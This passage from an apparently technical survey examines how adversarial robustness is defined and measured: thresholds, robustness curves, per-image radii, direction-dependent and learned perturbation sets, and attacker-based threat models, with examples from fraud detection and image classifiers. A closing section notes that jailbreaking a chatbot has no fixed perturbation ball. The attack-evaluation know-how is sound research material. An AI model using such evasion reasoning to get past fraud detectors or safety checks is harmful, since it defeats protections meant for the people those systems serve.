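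It also makes the threshold depend on the model's weaknesses. In the earlier example with strokes, background and texture, suppose one classifier uses only the texture, with an offset of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.002. An attack destroys 10% of its accuracy at an epsilon of about 0.017, and the texture still counts as robust at that threshold. If another classifier uses only the background, with an offset and standard deviation of 0.2, the same rule gives a threshold of 0.061, and the texture is non-robust. Relying on a more fragile feature lowers the threshold, which makes it easier for that feature to count as robust.

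Even for two ordinary forests, the same threshold may give very different results. When Gerlach and colleagues later trained forests on the payments data with newly tuned settings, clean accuracy was 77% and robust accuracy at the chosen threshold was 10%, which is an attack success rate of about 87% instead of the target of 10%. On the wine and ionosphere datasets, the later forests stayed close to the target.

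### What an attack costs

A fraudster can easily change the amount of a payment but may need months to build up a respectable account history. One could build the perturbation set from such costs:

$$\Delta(x) = \{\delta : \text{cost}(x,\, x+\delta) \le B\},$$

where the budget $B$ is what the attacker stands to gain. Suppose a fraudulent payment would bring in \$500. Using another device costs \$20, an aged account costs \$150, and reducing the payment by \$200 costs \$200 in lost proceeds. The fraudster can afford all three. A detector should then not rely on any pattern that those changes together would remove. An account history that costs \$2,000 to fake would be a robust feature at this budget, however small the change looks in the database.

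Costs are a better justification here than in image classification because changing a payment's record does not change its true label, which depends on who made the payment. But if a fraudster can afford to reproduce an honest customer's record exactly, the detector must treat the two records alike, just as an image classifier must treat two images alike when both can be perturbed into the same image halfway between them.

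Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, show how much depends on which changes are possible. An Lp ball around a financial record contains many impossible ones, with negative amounts or loan instalments that do not match the loan. It also lets the attacker edit fields such as credit-bureau records, which only an institution can change. On loan data, Zeng and colleagues first ran an unrestricted attack and discarded the impossible results, which left an average of 3.7 valid records that changed the model's answer. When they made the attack respect the rules during its search and edit only the fields open to a borrower, it found 2,832.3. The size limit was the same in both cases. (This resembles the result for capped L1 attacks, which did far better when they accounted for the cap during the search.)

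On the payments data that Gerlach and colleagues also used, following the rules for valid records increased the number of valid attacks, and restricting which fields the attacker could change then suppressed those attacks. So invalid records and fields the attacker cannot reach are separate problems.

FraudBench still depends on an arbitrary threshold. Its main attack uses an L∞ limit of 0.1 after rescaling, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for a numerical field. If payments have a standard deviation of \$200, the attacker can alter one by up to \$20. Switching between two categories counts as a change of size 1, ten times the limit, even if it costs the fraudster nothing. Replacing the limit with a budget would require estimates of what each change costs the fraudster, and these would go out of date as criminals found cheaper methods.

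Robust accuracy is a poor score for fraud detection because fraud is rare. In one of the card datasets, only 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, so a detector that approves every payment has a robust accuracy of 99.83% at every threshold. Zeng and colleagues use a measure that focuses on how well a model finds the fraudulent payments.

### Robustness curves

None of these rules produces a threshold that everyone should accept. Risse and colleagues recommend plotting the error at every threshold instead. For a classifier $C$ and a distance $d$, the robustness curve is

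$$E_C(\varepsilon) = \Pr\big[\text{some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \text{ has } C(x') \ne y\big],$$

which is one minus robust accuracy. It starts at the clean error and can only rise.

Here are two invented classifiers with different curves.

| Classifier | Error at ε = 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5% | 10% | 40% | 90% |
| Q | 15% | 20% | 30% | 45% |

P is better at 2/255 and Q is better at 4/255. If the curves are straight between these points, they cross at 3/255, where both errors are 25%. A researcher who reports only 2/255 would recommend P, and one who reports only 8/255 would recommend Q by a wide margin. Risse and colleagues prove that curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite lists of thresholds with none in common, they construct data and two classifiers where one is better at every threshold on the first list and the other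 is better at every threshold on the second.

They also found crossings between real networks when they tested five small CIFAR-10 models, one trained ordinarily and four trained for robustness in different ways. The KW method trains on a provable bound on the loss, and the two MMR methods push decision boundaries away from the training images.

| Epsilon | Ordinary | Adversarial training | KW | MMR with adversarial training | MMR for several norms |
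|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training has the lowest error at 1/255 but the highest of the four robust methods at 8/255. Four of the ten pairs of networks change order somewhere in the table, though two of those four depend on a difference of a single percentage point and could easily disappear in a rerun. Five networks are too few to estimate how often such changes occur in general, but they are enough to show that one threshold can give a misleading ranking. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported only one threshold.

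A curve can also show that a network has adapted to its training threshold. For MNIST networks trained at 0.1, Risse and colleagues found a change of slope near 0.1, as if training had pushed the decision boundaries only just past that threshold. The effect was more extreme in the adversarially trained network studied by Tramèr and colleagues, which lost nearly all its robust accuracy just past its training threshold.

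Reporting a curve still requires choosing a norm. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only rescales the curve horizontally, by the ratio of the two dual norms of its weights. With the earlier weights of 3, −1 and 0.5, the error at an L∞ threshold of 0.1 equals the error at an L2 threshold of about 0.14. But each classifier has its own ratio, so two curves that cross in L2 may not cross in L∞.

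A curve also doesn't show the perturbation size at which true labels start to change. Past that size, a lower error can mean that the classifier is ignoring changes that people would notice. In the example, Q's advantage over P at 8/255 would matter less if perturbations of that size could change the true class of many images, but on CIFAR-10 they seem to do so for only a few percent.

### The largest safe change for each image

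A robustness curve combines all the images into one percentage. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, instead estimates, for each image, the largest $\varepsilon$ at which a network provably keeps the correct answer. The paper calls this the critical $\varepsilon$ of the input. We will call it the image's radius to avoid confusion with the critical epsilon of a feature, since it belongs to one image and one network.

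A verifier can only check whether an image is safe at a given threshold, so finding the largest safe threshold requires a search. If the verifier proves that an image is safe at 0.02, the image is also safe at 0.01, so the search continues above 0.02. Some checks take too long to finish, so the method runs several at once and cancels any that another result has made unnecessary.

The robustness curve is the cumulative distribution of these radii, with misclassified images counted as zero. Two networks may both have 80% robust accuracy at 0.02, with most radii just above 0.02 in one and far above it in the other. They may also fail on different images, which can be seen only from the radius of each image. Bosman and colleagues found that an image with a large radius in one MNIST network usually has a large one in others too, though less consistently for test images than for training images.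 Some images that were easy to attack in one network needed a much larger change in another.

For 11 of the 12 widely used MNIST networks studied, a statistical test supported a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii are normally distributed. Suppose the median radius is 0.02 and the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5. Then about 16% of images have a radius below 0.012 and another 16% have a radius above 0.033. If the pattern held generally, the median and this standard deviation would be enough to describe the whole curve. However, most of the adversarially trained networks, for which people most want such a summary, did not follow it.

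The method also takes a lot of computation, and for some CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, the verifier took too long to give dependable distributions. Attacks take much less computation, but they only give an upper limit on each radius.

### Averaging over thresholds

A whole curve is awkward to put in a table. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, reduce it to its average height, which they call expected robustness:

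$$\text{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} \text{Acc}_\varepsilon\, d\varepsilon,$$

where $\text{Acc}_\varepsilon$ is robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_g$ is the largest threshold of interest. In terms of the radii, each image contributes its radius divided by $\varepsilon_g$, up to a maximum of 1. With $\varepsilon_g = 8/255$, an image with a radius of 6/255 contributes 0.75, whereas ordinary robust accuracy would count it as a complete failure.

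They used the measure to compare two ways of adapting existing networks to new tasks. One trains adversarially at the full threshold from the start. The other begins with ordinary training and raises the threshold gradually. At 4/255, the gradual method had the higher average in all 30 combinations of network and dataset, but the lower robust accuracy in 9 of them. For one network learning to recognise dog breeds, the results were:

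| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Average from 0 to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full threshold from the start | 68.9% | 31.6% | 50.6% |
| Gradually rising threshold | 78.4% | 26.3% | 53.2% |

Which network is better depends on the attacker. The average treats every attack size up to the limit as equally likely, but Ngnawé and colleagues say other weightings may suit particular applications. Equal weights make sense if attackers differ in how much they can change the input. An attacker who can use the full 4/255 will normally do so, and the first network is better against that attacker.

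The average still depends on the largest perturbation size it includes. For the two invented classifiers, averaging from 0 to 4/255 gives P 84% and Q 79%, but averaging from 0 to 8/255 gives P 59% and Q 71%.

For a linear feature, averaging changes even less. Its robust usefulness falls linearly as $\varepsilon$ grows (ignoring the limits on pixel values), so its average from 0 to $\varepsilon_g$ equals its value at $\varepsilon_g/2$. The background in the earlier example has an L∞ critical epsilon of 0.2, so it is non-robust at 0.3. Its average from 0 to 0.3 is still positive, because that average equals its value at 0.15.

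## Definitions of robustness that do not rest on one fixed ball

Lp balls cause trouble because they rank changes differently from people, so one might look for a distance that ranks them the same way. Tramèr and colleagues define what such a distance would have to do. A distance $d$ is aligned with the true label if, for every image $x$,

$$h^\star(x_1) = h^\star(x) \ne h^\star(x_2) \ \Rightarrow\ d(x,x_1) < d(x,x_2).$$

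Every image with the same true label as $x$ must be closer to $x$ than any image with a different label. L2 distance fails this test on the 4 from the opening example. If the moved strokes turn it into a 9, that change has an L2 size of 4.5. Sliding the same 4 a few pixels sideways leaves it a 4, but might blank 60 inked pixels and fill 60 blank ones, a change with an L2 size of 11.

### Why the right distance is as hard as the task

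Anyone who could build an aligned distance for digits would already have solved digit recognition. They could store one labelled image of each digit and give each new image the label of the nearest stored one. If the new image is a 4, alignment guarantees that the stored 4 is the nearest, because only the stored 4 shares its label. This method is right on every image that has a label, and it needs only ten examples.

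Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned, so the two problems are equally hard.

In practice, one might build this 0-or-1 distance from a trained network instead of a perfect classifier. The perturbation set would then contain exactly the images that the network labels the same as the original, so the network would be perfectly robust by construction, even where its labels are wrong.

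The proof rules out a perfect distance, but not better ones. Alignment must hold for every pair of images, however far apart, while a robustness test only needs a set of changes that keep the label, preferably a more varied set than a small Lp ball. The alternatives below all require less than alignment.

### Scoring against the true label after the change

One could keep the ball and change the scoring. The error of a classifier $C$ is then

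$$\Pr\big[\text{some } \delta\in\Delta(x) \text{ has } C(x+\delta) \ne h^\star(x+\delta)\big],$$

where changes that leave no readable class do not count. This score counts both a sensitivity error on a greyed background and an invariance error on an altered digit. The same substitution works for features, by averaging the worst value of $h^\star(x+\delta)\cdot f(x+\delta)$ instead of $y\cdot f(x+\delta)$.

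This is close to what Tramèr and colleagues call the broadest definition of an adversarial example, which is any input designed to make the classifier get it wrong. They add that researchers moved to small Lp changes because the broad definition relies on human labels.

An attack that aims at the true label would need that label for the altered image at every step. Tramèr and colleagues took 100 steps per image when they attacked their own MNIST networks, so 10,000 test images would require a million labels. Their human study collected 4,000. Having people judge only the final image of each attack requires far fewer labels, and Bartoldson and colleagues did this when they removed invalid images from CIFAR-10. But this does not make the attack search for invariance errors.

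True-label scoring also needs a limit on the perturbations. Without one, the adversary can replace every test image with one that the classifier gets wrong, so any classifier that makes even one mistake has zero robust accuracy.

### A radius for each image

A fixed $\varepsilon$ sets the same radius for an image close to another class as for one far from every other class. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) illustrates the problem with three points. Two of them are close together and belong to different classes, so a large radius makes their balls overlap and no classifier can be robust at both. A radius small enough for those two is much smaller than it could be for the third point, which is far from the other class.

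Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, prove that for some distributions, even a slightly excessive radius makes the best robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of the data. For example, if one class sits at 0 on a line and the other at 1, a radius of 0.51 makes the intervals around them overlap. Any classifier must then fail on at least one class, so a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has as low a robust error as any other.

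They would like a classifier to be constant around each point for as far as the most accurate classifier is. Nobody knows that classifier, so they substitute a distance that anyone can measure. Let $\rho(x_i)$ be the distance from the example $x_i$ to the nearest example with a different label. The radius for $x_i$ is $c\cdot\rho(x_i)$, and the error is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\big[\,C(x') \ne y_i \ \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x_i\| < c\,\rho(x_i)\,\big].$$

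If $c$ is at most one half, balls around examples with different labels never overlap, because neither radius can exceed half the distance between the two examples. Here are the radii with $c = 1/2$ for four points that Chowdhury and Urner use as an example.

| Point | Class | Distance to the other class | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (−1, 1.1) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
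| (1, 2) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

A classifier whose boundary is the horizontal line at height 1 has no robust error at a fixed radius of 0.1, although the line runs needlessly close to the point (1, 0.9). With the adaptive radii, the classifier fails on that point, which is one of the four, so its robust error is 25%. A boundary that rises to 1.45 on the right classifies all four points robustly under the adaptive radii.

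Chowdhury and Urner also use the balls for training, by drawing random points from each ball and giving them its centre's label. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on these points still approaches perfect accuracy as the data grow, provided each input has only one correct label. Their experiments use small synthetic datasets.

On digits, the adaptive radius does not help much. In L∞, the MNIST classes are so far apart that with $c = 1/2$ every image would get a radius of at least 0.37, which allows greying the background by 0.3 but also many edits that change the digit. In L2, two black-and-white digits with 100 inked pixels each are at most $\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1$ apart, so the radius is at most 7.1. Raising the blank pixels of such a digit by 0.3 is a change of L2 size 7.8, which is always outside that radius.

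The method adjusts the size of each ball but not its shape, so it cannot correct a norm that ranks changes wrongly. Its radii are also based on distances between collected images, which cannot show that a threshold is safe.

### Limits that depend on direction

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* changes the shape. The idea is that a change is dangerous to the extent that it moves an image towards an image of another class. For each image $x$, the method takes stored training images $\tilde x$ from all the other classes, 50 per class on ImageNet, and computes

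$$d(x,\delta) = \max_{\tilde x}\ \frac{\max(\langle \delta,\ \tilde x - x\rangle,\ 0)}{\tfrac12\,\|\tilde x - x\|_2^2}.$$

The inner product in the numerator measures how far $\delta$ goes in the direction of $\tilde x$. The paper calls the whole expression projected displacement. A value of 1 means the change covers half the distance to some stored image, and a value of 2 means it covers the full distance. A movement away from every stored image counts as zero, however large it is.

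This reverses the L2 ranking in the opening example. Suppose the moved strokes turn the 4 into a stored 9, which differs from the 4 in 20 pixels.

| Change to the 4 | L2 size | Projected displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Moved strokes | 4.5 | 2 |
| Blank pixels raised by 0.3 | 7.8 | 0.3 |

A threshold of 1 allows the grey background but excludes the new digit, and no L2 ball can do both. For black-and-white digits, raising the blank pixels by 0.3 gives a score of at most 0.6, regardless of which images the method has stored.

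But the new digit scored 2 only because the method had stored that exact 9. Suppose someone turns one digit into another by rewriting 25 pixels, and the nearest stored image of the new digit is in different handwriting and differs from the original in 150 pixels, including those 25. The edit then scores only 0.33. It scores above 1 only if some stored image of another class is within 50 pixels of the original. So the set can still contain edits that change the digit, depending on which images the method has stored.

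The same problem should be worse for photographs. A change of L2 size 19 was enough to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. A change's score is at most its L2 size divided by half the distance to the nearest stored image, so if that image is 130 away, the pineapple change scores at most 0.29.

Backgrounds that differ between classes also cause problems. In the made-up example with strokes, background and texture, if the only stored image is the average image of the other class, switching the strokes to that class scores 0.4 and switching the background scores 1.6, because the background accounts for most of the L2 distance. A threshold of 1 then lets the adversary switch the strokes but not the background. In one of the paper's own illustrations, changing the background of a photograph also scores higher (1.4) than changing the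 object (0.68).

To fix this, the paper counts only the pixels of the object, which a separate network outlines. The background change then scores 0 and the object change scores 1.78. This gives the ranking one would want, but it requires trusting the outline and deciding beforehand that backgrounds are irrelevant. The paper notes that one could also use the same outline in an Lp norm.

For the main test, the researchers applied 150 corruptions (30 kinds at five strengths, including noise, blur, fog and compression) to 5,000 ImageNet photographs as safe changes. The unsafe changes were differences between two photographs of different classes, which turn one photograph entirely into the other. Many of the safe corruptions were as large in L∞ as the unsafe changes. Projected displacement separated the two groups, and the researchers rate it as competitive with DreamSim, a distance tuned on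 many human similarity judgements. However, replacing a whole photograph is an easy unsafe change to recognise, and the test does not include small local edits like the pineapple, which are harder.

They also tested networks from the RobustBench leaderboard at an L∞ limit of 16/255, with and without a limit on projected displacement. Adding that limit raised robust accuracy from 25% to 32% for the best network and from 4% to 17% for the worst, which overtook the second-worst. They take the rise as a sign that the added limit removes unsafe changes. But any added limit shrinks the perturbation set, which can only raise robust accuracy. As written, the added limit is also 16/255 (0.063), so it would exclude even the grey background from the table above.

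The attack searched the L∞ ball first, then moved its result into the smaller set. Clipping an attack afterwards can weaken it greatly, as Shirian and colleagues found with L1 attacks. The paper accepts that a tailored attack would probably give lower accuracies. Such an attack would be fairly easy to build, because the set is an intersection of half-spaces and standard methods can search it.

An ideal version of the measure uses the actual point where the true label changes in each direction. Under this version, the true labelling is robust at threshold 1, and any classifier that is not robust at that threshold must mislabel some image, so robustness cannot conflict with accuracy. Computing this measure requires the true label of every possible image, which is the obstacle described at the start of this section.

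### Separate limits for separate fields

In a table of records, the columns have different meanings, and one limit for all of them makes little sense. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-Uniform Perturbations*, replace the ball with

$$\Delta = \{\delta : \|\Omega\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $\Omega$ is a matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others. If only the diagonal of $\Omega$ is non-zero, each field has its own limit of $\varepsilon/\Omega_{ii}$. A field that the attacker cannot alter gets a limit of zero. For example, a malicious Android app may need permission to read the phone's location, and removing the permission would disable the attack along with the evidence.

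Another choice of $\Omega$ uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the data and limits $\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$, known as the Mahalanobis distance. This favours changes that follow the usual relations between fields. Suppose age and number of dependents among credit applicants each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Raising both by 1 has a Mahalanobis size of 1.05, while raising one and lowering the other by 1 has a size of 3.16, although both changes have an L2 size of 1.41.

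Erdemir and colleagues trained small networks to detect malware, bad credit risks and spammers. They perturbed only the records of the malicious or risky class, since nobody gains by making an honest account look like a spammer's. They report that networks trained with these perturbation sets withstood attacks from earlier research better than networks trained with a uniform L2 ball.

They also tried giving larger limits to fields that correlate more strongly with the label, on the ground that more important fields should have more room to vary. This has an odd consequence for robust features, which the paper does not discuss. With two equally common classes, the usefulness of a single standardised field is its correlation with the label, $|\rho_i|$. If its limit is $t\,|\rho_i|$, its robust usefulness is

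$$|\rho_i| - t\,|\rho_i| = (1-t)\,|\rho_i|.$$

This reaches zero at $t = 1$ for every field. The limits therefore make all individual fields equally robust, whatever the data are like. That may be fine for training a detector, but one cannot use such a set to sort individual fields into robust and non-robust ones.

The covariance version also transfers poorly to images. MNIST digits are centred, so the pixels near the corners are blank in practically every image and have almost no variance. Greying them is harmless, but the change has a very large Mahalanobis size, so the set excludes it. Moving a stroke can change which digit people see, yet the set allows it because it resembles ordinary variation in handwriting and has a small Mahalanobis size. Mahalanobis distance measures how realistic a change is, and a realistic change can still make people read the digit as a 9. Fixed limits for each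 pixel also fail, because the strokes that matter are in a different place in every image.

### Distances learned by a neural network

Researchers have also tried to learn the distance from data. A learned perceptual distance runs both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses $\phi$:

$$\Delta(x) = \{\delta : \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\| \le \varepsilon\}.$$

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) describes how Laidlaw and colleagues used one such distance, LPIPS, for adversarial training in 2021. The resulting networks resisted L∞ and L2 changes, recolouring and small spatial distortions without being trained on any of those attacks separately. Earlier methods needed a separate attack for each type of change.

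Dai and colleagues are less convinced that the method generalises. They point out that the LPIPS attack was the strongest of those tested, and that its perturbation set contains a large part of the others. On this reading, the networks resisted the other attacks because they had trained on a larger set that already included most of them, not because they had generalised to new kinds of attack.

An LPIPS ball may well include a recoloured background, as the results for recolouring suggest, but it is more doubtful that it would exclude the altered digit. A 4 with its top closed still looks very much like the original 4, while a 4 on a bright red background looks quite different from one on black. Two pictures can look alike and have different labels, so even a distance that perfectly matched human judgements of similarity could wrongly rank closing the top as a smaller change than recolouring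 the background.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* raises a further weakness of learned distances. They are neural networks, so they have adversarial examples of their own. An attacker may find an image that looks quite different to people but is close to the original under the learned distance, or the reverse. The sets of images these distances permit also have irregular shapes, so an attack that steps outside one can't easily find the nearest permitted point.

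Dai and colleagues take a different approach and assume that the perturbation set used in training will turn out to be too small. They let a perturbation set be any function $N(x)$ that assigns a collection of inputs to $x$, including $x$ itself, and measure how much a network's features $\phi$ move within it:

$$V(\phi,N) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)} \|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

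They prove that when the attacker uses a larger set than the one used in training, the increase in loss is at most a constant times the variation $V$ over the larger set. The defender doesn't know the larger set, but can sometimes bound the variation over it by the variation over the set used in training. For a single linear feature, tripling the radius of a ball triples $V$, so a small variation at radius 0.1 implies a fairly small one at 0.3. If the set used in training contains only the original image, its variation is zero, which gives no bound on the variation over any other set. Adding a penalty on variation to the method of Laidlaw and colleagues improved robust accuracy against LPIPS attacks by 21%.

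The penalty favors features that stay constant under perturbation, even when the label should change. If the perturbation set contains edited digits, low variation means that the features barely change in response to the edits. The theorem does not account for this problem because its loss uses the original label.

### Starting from the attacker

All these definitions start from an image and ask which changes are small or harmless. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that work on security should start from the attacker. They complain that papers on defences mostly study "abstract, toy games" with no specific threat behind them, and ask anyone who claims a security motive to give at least one realistic example for the chosen rules. (They exempt research with other motives.) They distinguish five sets of options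 that an attacker may have:

- a change to a given input that people cannot detect at all;
- any change to a given input that preserves its content;
- any input that looks genuine to a person;
- any input that carries a required content, such as working malware;
- any input whatsoever.

Their example of the second case is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers are on the attacker's side and put up with cropping, an added border or a recording of a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. The limit is set by what they will accept, so the attacker can recolour the background, however large that change is in any norm, but can't replace the match with another programme, because nobody would watch.

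The first case applies only when the attacker needs an undetectable change, and such situations are not easy to think of. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a hidden command to a voice assistant. The command only has to sound innocent, but they still have to assume that a person is listening and that the device doesn't confirm the order aloud. They concede that real products may not meet these conditions.

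The fourth case does away with the original input. A spammer can write any message that advertises the product, so there is no $x$ to measure a distance from. Let $A_+$ be all the inputs available to an attacker in class $+1$ and $A_-$ all those in class $-1$. With equally common classes and attackers on both sides, the robust usefulness of a feature becomes

$$\tfrac12\Big(\inf_{x\in A_+} f(x) \ -\ \sup_{x\in A_-} f(x)\Big).$$

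The formula is positive only if the feature's lowest value in one class is above its highest value in the other. A robust feature must then separate the classes perfectly, which is as hard as solving the whole task. The formula extends the definition by Ilyas and colleagues and does not come from Gilmer and colleagues, but almost every feature fails it, which suggests why a realistic set of perturbations can be too demanding to be useful for sorting features.

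Lp balls have the advantage that anyone can compute the same set from a norm and a radius, whereas projected displacement depends on the stored images and a learned distance depends on the chosen network. Carlini and colleagues give the usual argument for Lp balls, which is that they serve as a minimum test.

Whether this defence holds depends on the application. The ball must lie inside the attacker's set for a failure in the ball to prove that a real attacker can succeed. The boxing match meets this condition, because the viewers would not mind noise of 8/255. In the loan data that Zeng and colleagues studied, the ball contains records that no borrower could submit, and a model that fails only on those may be quite safe. Passing in the ball does not show that a classifier is robust to cropping, which can change many pixels by nearly their full range.

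### Language models

Researchers have not agreed on a ball for language models. One could count changed words, as L0 counts changed pixels, but a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the request the same. Ismailov and Asanova, by contrast, reversed the meaning of a programming task by swapping "max" for "min". A one-word limit would exclude the paraphrase but allow the swap. The greyed background and the edited digit pose the same problem, but it is more extreme in text, which has no equivalent of faint noise that is certain to preserve the meaning.

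The attacker usually has no original text to preserve either. Someone who wants a chatbot to give harmful instructions can type anything that leads to them, which is the fourth or fifth case on the list by Gilmer and colleagues. The output is often free text instead of one of ten classes, so there is no label $y$ to compare it with. A tester has to decide which prompts count as the same request and which answers count as failures, and testers who decide differently will get robustness scores that cannot be compared.
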